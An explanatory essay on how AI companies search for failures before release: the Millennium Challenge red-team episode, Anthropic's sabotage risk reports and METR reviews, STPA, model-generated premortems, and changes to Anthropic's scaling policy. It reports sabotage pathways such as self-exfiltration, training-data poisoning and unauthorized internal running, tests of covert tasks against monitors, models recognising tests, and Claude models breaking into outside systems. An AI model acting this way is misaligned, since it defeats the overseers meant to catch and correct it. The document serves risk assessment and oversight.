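A rehearsal is useful only if the people running it accept its results. In the summer of 2002, the US military held Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise that combined computer simulations with live forces. It was meant to test new ideas about fighting a fast, high-technology war. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, the opposing side, whose forces resembled those of Iraq or Iran.

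Van Riper expected the American side, Blue, to attack first, so he struck as soon as its ships came within range. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) describes missiles launched from land, aircraft and commercial ships while swarms of speedboats carrying explosives attacked. The simulated attack sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier, in perhaps ten minutes, and the controllers then refloated the fleet.

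Van Riper set out his objections in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The controllers officially counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them major warships, based on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". From July 29, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave instructions to his chief of staff. Controllers had Red switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and planned to turn off any that survived. When Blue could not muster enough force to capture four islands, the controllers had Red surrender two.

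At a press briefing, General Buck Kernan, whose command ran the exercise, said that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an ordinary exercise (U.S. Department of Defense, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). Thousands of real troops were taking part, and the transport planes were available for only 36 hours. If Red had used lasting chemical weapons on the landing area in a war, the force would have waited or gone elsewhere, but the troops in the exercise could do neither. Kernan emphatically denied that anyone had decided the outcome beforehand.

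He also attributed the sinking to how the exercise was run. The live ships had to stay in approved training lanes near the coast, and the software placed the simulated fleet in the same position. The Navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. Controllers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because they were shooting at commercial traffic. If he was right, the loss of 19 ships is a poor estimate of what a real fleet would lose.

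But Blue's later victory is no better as evidence. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, as quoted by Zenko, says that Red's freedom was "eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". Its summary nevertheless calls the exercise the most realistic assessment of the command's concepts to date. Kernan was more careful at the briefing, where he put forward only two of the four main concepts and said the other two needed more work.

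Refloating the ships was reasonable, because 13,500 people would have lost most of their training if the exercise had stopped there. The mistake was to keep treating the exercise as a test of the concepts after the controllers had begun deciding the results. A company that runs a tabletop exercise may face the same choice if its team loses in the first ten minutes. It can restart so that everyone gets some practice, but it should first write down how the team lost and who has to fix the weakness.

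Van Riper gave six copies of his report to senior leaders and never heard back, according to Zenko. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) recounts that a researcher requested the report in 2013 and received a partly declassified copy eleven years later. But General B. B. Bell, who commanded Blue, told Zenko that the defeat had convinced him of the value of red teaming, and he estimated that he later had at least 20 red teams set up.

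The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) compares the exercise with a Japanese war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942. Several Japanese carriers sank in the game, but the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending the officers who had planned the battle. Japan then lost four carriers in the real battle. People retell the story because the game's result came true, so it can't show how often such games predict events.

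### Techniques for intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies teach analysts structured analytic techniques, step-by-step methods meant to expose assumptions and reduce bias. These include the premortem and analysis of competing hypotheses. In the second, the analyst lists the possible explanations for an event, marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and favours the one with the least evidence against it.

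Agencies have prescribed these techniques much more readily than they have tested them. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) found that American agencies did not evaluate the techniques systematically. The paper's own small review found that reports using them generally considered a wider range of outcomes. Like Mitchell's count of reasons, that finding doesn't show whether the analysts were right.

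In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), one of the few tests of accuracy, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami gave 50 analysts a problem with probabilities that could be calculated exactly. Analysts who had just learned the analysis of competing hypotheses were slightly less accurate than those who used no particular method. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts cut the error by 61%. Premortems might do better, since the study tested only one technique on one artificial problem, but the result is a good reason not to assume that an orderly method produces accurate judgements.

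Training can improve forecasts of real events. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analysed four years of a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Less than an hour of training in probability and common biases improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. The researchers could measure this because forecasters gave numerical probabilities for questions with clear deadlines. An AI company could measure its staff's accuracy in the same way by asking them, before a release, how likely each failure on their premortem list is to occur within six months.

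Such records would also show whether a team is overconfident. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes checked about 1,500 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts against what happened. The analysts were generally accurate but tended to be less confident than their record justified. A premortem could therefore make such people's probabilities less accurate by lowering their confidence further.

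## How AI companies look for failures before release

There seems to be no public account of an AI company holding a premortem in Klein's form before releasing a model, although some companies may hold them privately. Several companies have published safety frameworks, which set out how they assess and limit severe risks and mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting. But as Mylius (2025) points out in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, the frameworks don't describe a systematic method for working out what could go wrong. It is unclear whether the workshops include premortems or are ordinary meetings, where nobody may want to delay the launch.

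The closest practice on public record is the risk report, a company's written argument about how much risk its models pose and why. Anthropic published a pilot report in October 2025 on Claude Opus 4, which it had released in May. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) said they knew of no similar document from another frontier developer.

### Nine pathways to catastrophe

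Anthropic (2025) limited the pilot to sabotage, which it defined as a model's own misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The pilot did not cover people using a model to do harm, or milder faults such as flattery.

The argument starts with the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide what it was doing, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next. Some of the evidence that it could not reliably hide its actions came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to finish an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing before acting, it kept mentioning the secret task, which made it easy to catch. Anthropic admitted that better prompting might have made the model noticeably better at such tests.

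Anthropic then considered nine ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe. For each, it estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how hard the most difficult step would be.

| Pathway | Frequency needed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately doing safety research badly | High | Low |
| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Low | High |
| Hiding weaknesses in code for later models to use | Low | High |
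| Poisoning the training data of later models | Moderate | Moderate |
| Leaking secrets to damage the developer | Low | Low |
| Copying itself out of the company and running on its own | Low | High |
| Running inside the company for a long time without permission | Moderate | High |
| Sabotaging research at another AI developer | Varies | Varies |
| Sabotaging decisions in a major government | High | Moderate |

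Each of the nine pathways could make a catastrophe possible later, though none is a catastrophe in itself. Anthropic expected nearly all the risk of this kind to come from these pathways, or from others similar enough for the same safeguards to work. It therefore reasoned that a strong case against every pathway would give fairly high assurance overall.

Misbehaviour is easier to notice when it is frequent or hard to carry out. To copy itself out of the company, a model would have to get several hard steps right without leaving evidence, and Opus 4 would probably make a mistake. Anthropic wrote that a handful of clear sabotage attempts could lead it to remove the model from important work, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely. To turn this into a failure plan, the company would have to replace "a handful" with a number and name the person who decides.

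Leaking secrets takes only one easy act, so Anthropic found it the hardest pathway to rule out. It also thought leaks were the furthest from directly causing a catastrophe. Overall, it judged the risk of sabotage very low but not negligible.

### Asking who would notice

In his talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Samuel Bowman (2025), who co-wrote the pilot, said the team had hoped to make three independent arguments: that the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend to, and that the company would stop it if it tried. None was strong enough. Without monitoring, current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things". The team also couldn't rule out a rare conversation that pushed the model out of its normal character, and no frontier company had all the infrastructure needed to show it could catch every attempt. The team instead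 defended a few dozen smaller claims and combined them differently for each pathway.

The team spent most of the last several months gathering information. They would imagine the model had done something strange, then ask who would see it, whom they would tell, and how quickly the people responsible would respond. They talked to hundreds of people to find out.

These questions are close to a premortem because they assume that the model has already misbehaved, but they are about what the company would do next rather than how it got into trouble. The work also turned up practical faults, including a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, even though the case against two or three of the pathways depended on it. A company could probably find such faults without writing a 60-page report, but it would have to ask the people who run the systems.

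Anthropic's researchers had written detailed safety arguments for imaginary future models, but working with a real model and the company's actual security changed their focus "quite dramatically", according to Bowman. Klein's premortem procedure starts with a briefing on the plan for a similar reason.

The report took about six months, so it came out five months after Opus 4 was released, too late to inform the release decision. Bowman expected later reports to be faster, and Anthropic now plans to publish one every three to six months. Even at that pace, a report is more likely to inform decisions about a model's continued use than about its launch. A premortem takes an hour, so a team can hold one before every launch.

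### Arguing that harm is unlikely

People doing a premortem assume that a failure has happened and look for its causes, while people writing a risk report judge how likely a failure is. In its pilot report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unlikely to poison a later model's training data, because Opus 4 had shown almost no sign of a motive and would have to alter a good deal of data without leaving obvious evidence.

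In a premortem on the same danger, the leader would announce that the new model has a hidden goal and that last year's model put it there. One engineer might write that two teams had each thought the other was checking the data, and another that the team had skipped a check to meet a deadline. Both explanations are about the company rather than the model, and few employees would volunteer them for a document the company intends to publish.

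Koehler's work on explanation suggests that someone who spends months explaining why a model is safe could become more confident than the evidence justifies. A premortem should counter this tendency, because participants assume the release has failed and explain why.

A premortem can't replace a risk report, because a company has to judge how likely a failure is before it can decide whether to release a model. People in a premortem also don't have to support what they write, whereas a risk report must include evidence that reviewers can challenge. The two would work well together if staff held the premortem first and gave their list to the report's writers, who would have to answer each item or admit that they could not.

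### Whether the list is complete

A strong case against nine listed pathways does not protect against a tenth that was left off the list. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, openly addresses this by making "Threat modeling is sufficient" one of its eight main claims about misalignment. By then the list of pathways had shrunk to eight and no longer included leaks.

Anthropic spends about two pages on that claim and nine on the first, that models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight in secret. A shorter argument isn't necessarily weaker, but it is easier to collect evidence about what a model can do than about what a team has failed to imagine. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into outside systems because of a misconfiguration. These break-ins fit none of the eight pathways.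 They don't refute the claim, because the list covers routes to catastrophe and the break-ins were far less serious, but they do suggest that a company also needs a way to look for smaller failures.

A premortem could test the claim if the participants had not seen the list. Suppose two teams work separately, each comes up with ten pathways, and five appear on both teams' lists. Each team has found half of the other's pathways, which suggests that each has found about half of all the pathways. The total would then be about 20, of which the teams have found 15. This estimate assumes that the teams think independently, but colleagues tend to think of the same things, so the real total would probably be higher.

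The report also lists four limitations:

- Models might be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes.
- Capabilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.
- Models might more often recognise that someone is testing them.
- Some misalignment that appears only in particular situations might be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects.

A premortem would treat one of these possibilities as a fact, because a team can easily agree that each might be true and then carry on as before. If the leader says that the model behaved well in every test because it recognised that it was being tested, the team has to think about how the model could tell, and may find something it can change.

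Anthropic also included a two-page review of the assessment, written by Claude. A model can read a long document quickly and spot contradictions that its authors missed. But if the company's models had a hidden goal, a review by one of them would be an unreliable way to find it. Claude's approval is therefore weak evidence of safety, but any specific mistake it finds is useful because people can check it.

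The report covered an unreleased model, known only as Model 2, that Anthropic was using internally. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of this model than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in what models could do.

### What outside reviewers found

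METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the pilot. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts and other private material. A team within Anthropic wrote a separate critique. Both groups agreed with the company's risk estimate but doubted parts of the evidence. Bowman and colleagues say that drafting the report and working with the reviewers led the company to revise its threat models substantially. The company also changed how it trained models so that their written reasoning would more faithfully reflect what they were doing.

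Later reviews were more critical. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but disputed parts of the reasoning and evidence. It was mainly concerned that the model might have recognised some of the alignment tests as tests, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring. In May, METR (2026) found that a section on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. In both cases, METR expected Anthropic to publish a revised version.

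In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

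They agree for a reason that will weaken as models improve. If a model is safe mostly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each new model needs a fresh assessment, and Anthropic had just reported that its best capability tests were becoming less useful. A company in this position should put more effort into planning how to respond to failures, because it has less reason to trust its forecast.

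Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as relatively lightweight and worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much more access for its next review, which covered automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

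Outside readers need precise wording as well as access. Three days after Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, it clarified that its staff had tried to defeat one key part of the monitoring system rather than the whole system. A reader of the original could easily have assumed that the whole system had withstood an attack.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), had been sceptical of the reports but came to value how much unflattering information Anthropic disclosed, provided it was not leaving out the worst. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers lack something more basic, a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught it to pass them.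 Reviewers can therefore check a company's argument for consistency and honesty more easily than they can check whether its conclusion is right.

Some of the evidence on other companies also comes from METR. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, examining the risks from AI agents working inside their own organisations. The pilot shows that an outside group can examine several competitors in the same way, but it shows less about how each company looks for failures when no outsider is involved.

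### Tracing each command

Engineers in aviation, rail and defence look for failures more methodically, using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). STPA treats an accident as a failure of control and examines every command that is supposed to keep a system safe. Mylius applied it to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might steal the company's code.

The first step is to list the losses people want to avoid and the hazards that could cause them. Mylius chose the loss of intellectual property and, from 18 hazards, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company. The second step is to map who or what controls each part of the system, including people, teams and software, along with the commands they give and the information they get back.

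In the third step, the analyst considers four ways each command could be unsafe: nobody gives it, someone gives it when they shouldn't, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. One command on Mylius's map is the safety team's order to shut the agent down. The team might not give the order while the agent is stealing code, or might give it when the agent has done nothing wrong. It might also give the order too late, or keep the agent off long after dealing with the problem.

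The fourth step is to explain how each of these could happen. In one of Mylius's scenarios, the safety team detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown because the agent is doing urgent research. The team believes closer monitoring will be enough, and it lacks the authority to overrule the heads of research. The agent then steals the code. Similarly, people who saw the danger before the Challenger launch could not make the decision.

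This last step is very like a premortem, since the analyst assumes that something has gone wrong and looks for the cause. But people in a premortem write down whatever comes to mind, which favours vivid failures. An analyst using the map must also consider dull ones, such as a software bug that leaves some of the agent's memory in place after a command to erase it.

STPA is also unusually useful for writing failure plans because each way of getting the shutdown wrong points to something the plan should include. The plan needs a time limit and a named person in authority to prevent a late shutdown, and a clearer trigger to prevent an unnecessary one. Mylius suggests that companies share their scenarios with governments, which could use them to write incident plans and run tabletop exercises.

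There is little evidence that STPA works better than less formal methods. Mylius compared the analysis with an earlier safety argument for the same agent, but that argument was only meant as a sketch. In a trial at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that they probably could have used to prevent at least four major incidents if they had known about them earlier. That is a good result for the time they spent, but the claim about preventing incidents was made in hindsight, and no other pair of engineers spent the same five months using a different method. A fair test would resemble Gallop's torpedo experiment, with some teams using STPA and others a premortem on a real case whose outcome they didn't know.

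The method also depends on how complete the map is. If the analyst leaves out a contractor who runs some of the tests, the later steps won't reveal what happens when the contractor makes a mistake, however carefully they are done. A premortem might reveal it if someone who works with the contractor takes part.

### Asking a model what could go wrong

Mylius thinks AI models could do more of the work in STPA because the method divides it into small steps. A premortem is even easier to delegate to a model. Someone can give the model the release plan, tell it that the release failed and ask why. It will produce a long list of reasons in seconds, without the fear of upsetting a manager that might keep an employee quiet.

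A forecasting experiment gives some reason not to rely on one such list. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether models could identify in advance which questions their reasoning would depend on. The paper defines a crux as a question whose answer differs between separate attempts at the same forecast and could change the conclusion.

The researchers used 59 college basketball games and 15 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. For each game, a model read scouting reports and predicted the cruxes. The same model also wrote nine separate forecasts, and the researchers compared these in pairs to find where they differed. Before one game, the model predicted that the result might depend on free throws, but its forecasts instead differed on whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

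The predicted cruxes matched the real ones less often than the cruxes in two new lists, which the researchers made by shuffling the predicted and real cruxes together at random, matched each other. Shuffling makes the lists more alike because each then contains both kinds of crux. The result means that the model's predictions differed systematically from its later disagreements. It does not show that the model would have done better by guessing.

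The experiment is also quite different from a premortem on a product. A model could fail to predict its own disagreements and still identify the fault that causes a release to fail. Most of the models were small, and for the Metaculus events the model predicting the cruxes had only the question, while the forecasts used web searches.

The more useful finding for a company is that a single attempt leaves out a lot. Two basketball forecasts produced about four distinct cruxes, and nine produced 28, with no sign of levelling off. A company that uses a model for a premortem should therefore have it work through the release plan many times, starting afresh each time, and compare the results. Klein has people write their lists privately for much the same reason.

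A model can use only the information people have given it, however many times it runs. It can't factor in that the monitoring team lost two people last month, or that everyone ignores a certain alarm, unless somebody has written it down. A company could have its staff write their own lists of possible causes of failure before they see the model's, so that they don't just agree with it.

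## If-then safety commitments and how they compare with failure plans

A company that expects its future models to be dangerous can promise today what it will do when it builds them. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, Holden Karnofsky described a standard form for such promises, called the if-then commitment. He had helped develop the idea in 2023 and had encouraged AI companies to adopt it. In 2026 he led Anthropic's rewrite of its commitments. The rewrite dropped the company's general promise to pause.

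### Capability, safeguard and delay

In Karnofsky's scheme, if a model reaches a dangerous capability before the required safeguards are ready, the company delays deployment or development until they are. He wanted companies and governments to prepare for severe risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily, so the scheme adds no requirements for models that lack the capability.

His main example is a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A company could deploy such a model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get that help, and could store its weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. If the company couldn't meet both conditions, it should not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs.

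People who disagree about when AI will reach a given capability can support the same if-then commitment. Someone who expects the capability next year will expect strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive will expect the company to do little more than run tests. The commitment also helps the company plan, because if it expects to reach the capability in two years, it knows when the safeguards must be ready and can start hiring people to build them.

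It is hard to tell whether a model has the capability. Ideally, researchers would give novices a laboratory and the model, ask them to make a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model, but nobody can run that experiment safely. Companies usually give the model an easier task, such as answering biology questions, and reason that a model that fails it would give poor advice. Failure can show that a model falls short of the threshold, but a model that passes might still be little help in a laboratory. Karnofsky therefore suggested requiring safeguards once tests suggest that the capability is near.

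By 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, had if-then safety frameworks. OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. It would deploy a model only if the rating was medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing one only if the rating was high or lower. Google DeepMind defined critical capability levels but chose safeguards case by case, so its triggers were much more definite than its responses. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

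### A threshold in force

Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, has a threshold much like Karnofsky's example. The threshold covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

For these models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include automated filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic also controls which trusted users can bypass the filters, pays outsiders to look for ways around them, and protects the model weights against theft.

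The policy's misalignment threshold instead requires Anthropic to publish an analysis, after which its executives decide whether to restrict the model. The threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic promises to describe in its risk reports what its models can do, how they tend to behave and how it monitors them. It expects to be able to argue strongly that they won't commit such sabotage, but does not guarantee it.

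The table compares these commitments with the failure plan for an agent that uses a colleague's password.

| Part | If-then commitment | Failure plan |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Tests show a dangerous capability, or can no longer rule it out | A log shows an agent using a credential that nobody gave it |
| Action | Put the safeguards in place and, in Karnofsky's scheme, delay until they are ready | Suspend the agent and cancel every password it could have read |
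| Authority | At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy | The engineer on duty, who needs no approval |
| Rehearsal | Testers attack the safeguards, but Anthropic's policy has no drill for holding back a model | Staff run a tabletop exercise or an unannounced drill |
| Message | Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months | The company sends a notice it has already drafted to the owners of the data |
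| If people dispute the condition | At Anthropic, the same two executives decide | The agent stays off while staff investigate |

The most important difference is that most if-then commitments are triggered by what a model can do in testing, while a failure plan is triggered by something that has happened or that a model has done.

A capability trigger can take effect before anyone is harmed. This is essential for weapons risks, because a company can't take back advice its model has already given to a terrorist. But it's hard to predict how a model will behave from its capabilities. Two models may be equally good at finding passwords, and so fall on the same side of a capability threshold, even though only one of them uses passwords it shouldn't. A model well below every threshold can still delete a customer's records.

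An event trigger catches that kind of failure only after it has begun. The event may also show that the company's tests were wrong. If an agent breaks into a system it had seemed unable to enter, the company should suspend the agent and then check whether it has also crossed a capability threshold.

Keeping an if-then commitment can also hurt a company more than carrying out a failure plan. Suspending one agent overnight is a nuisance, but holding back a new model for months may lose a company its lead over its competitors. An engineer can have authority to suspend the agent, but executives will want to decide for themselves whether to hold back the model, and they have the most to lose from deciding that it has crossed a threshold.

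### Eight revisions in three years

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Tied safeguards to levels of capability, with a pause if the safeguards weren't ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a written case that a model is far from a threshold, and allowed six months instead of three between full assessments |
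| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold and dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the general promise to pause, and added risk reports, public goals and commitments that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Stated more clearly that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
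| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Clarified when AI-driven research crosses a threshold, and let Anthropic share fully unredacted risk reports with fewer staff |

Some of the early promises were poor guesses. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy automatically required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. Version 2.0 required only further evaluation of such a model. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the danger, and that it no longer thought this level of ability justified ASL-3.

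Other promises were harder to keep than Anthropic had expected. In its 2024 review of the first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and, in others, had not used some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The policy had also required a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but one set of tests was not designed to establish that margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk. It then replaced the margin with a more general requirement, because nobody could yet predict how large the margin should be.

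The clearest success was ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) says that having to meet this standard pushed it to develop better classifiers, and it put the safeguards into effect in May 2025. When it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it added the safeguards as a precaution, which is how Karnofsky's buffer should work. But the evidence is Anthropic's own account, and the company might have built good classifiers without the policy.

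In the same month, Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger from weapons advice was many users getting around the safeguards, rather than a few employees stealing a model. That may well be right, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a bad rule or relaxing a rule because it is about to apply.

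The threshold for AI research raises the same doubt. Under version 2.2, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a specific argument that the model was safe. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but noted that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 kept only a much higher threshold. By then, Anthropic had published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, which served some of the same purpose as the required argument.

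Under version 3.4, a model can cross the remaining threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. AI also meets the threshold if it plausibly doubles the rate of progress. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain.

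Anthropic clarified in July that a steady overall pace does not meet the threshold, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Suppose researchers start to run out of good ideas and progress would have halved, but AI tools make up the difference. The company would then depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold. This exclusion makes sense because Anthropic wants to identify the start of runaway acceleration, but the company concedes that this moment has been difficult to define.

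### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic replaced that approach in version 3.0 and gave three main reasons for doing so.

Capability thresholds turned out to be far more ambiguous than expected. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

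Anthropic had also hoped governments would act as models reached the thresholds, but governments moved slowly. Some of the safeguards it had envisaged might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable national intelligence services was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

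These problems are worse when companies compete. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic calls its public goals a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It grades its own progress toward these goals and can change them.

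Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that crosses the high threshold for automated research. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or is about to have such a model can make a strong case for safety, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

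Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor has weak safeguards. If Anthropic builds such a model and that competitor is two months behind, Anthropic lacks a clear lead, and not all its competitors have strong safeguards, so the policy leaves it free to pause or continue. A promise to pause would probably be most valuable to the public in this situation, but keeping it would probably also hurt Anthropic most.

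### GovAI's assessment and the critics' case

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old promise always had conditions. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and version 2.0 allowed it to do so if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it could lower if competitors had weaker ones, whereas it now starts with looser requirements that it will raise if competitors have stronger ones or if it has a clear lead.

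The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could require costly safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky proposes if-then commitments to make companies safer, but they can also make a company less honest when it judges its own tests.

Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0, mainly because they thought dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it, because Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards and its risk reports would cover models it used only internally. They also doubted Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. But they noted that Anthropic still set its own goals and graded its own progress. They suggested it could have promised minimum staffing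 for its safety goals, or required board approval to deploy models above a certain capability.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that openly abandoning a promise is better than quietly breaking it, but objects that people had relied on this one. When someone complained that the original policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that this person had evidently not read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

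Habryka nevertheless thinks that Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he calls unworkable, and wrong to have published it. He argues that a company should face consequences for breaking a promise even when breaking it is the best decision, because otherwise nobody has a reason to believe the next promise. In his defence, Hubinger says that he had described the policy's limits without claiming that they would never change.

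Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote Anthropic's pilot risk report, said the company had misjudged how favourable the political climate would be by 2026. He thought the new commitments still mattered somewhat because outsiders could verify more of them. Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to use its competitors' behaviour to excuse almost any release. He promised to admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant cost.

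### The pause of November 2026

Anthropic did hold models back later that year. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described four restrictions in an essay:

- Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse.
- It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
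- It had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable.

News reports tended to merge these measures. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applies the six weeks to the release, but the passage of Amodei's essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) applies them to pretraining. The release pause depends on the classifiers, and Amodei gave no fixed end date for it.

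The training delay was a new judgement. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" it needed better alignment and security than it then had before it could train the next generation. He added that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision, so it was not a response under a failure plan either.

The release pause looks more like an if-then commitment, because Amodei wrote that more capable models required better classifiers than Anthropic had. But neither Johnson nor Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that a written trigger caused the pause. Version 3.4 of the policy commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, but it has no general rule that misuse classifiers must improve before each more capable release. It also has no threshold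 for hacking, one of the dangers Johnson mentions.

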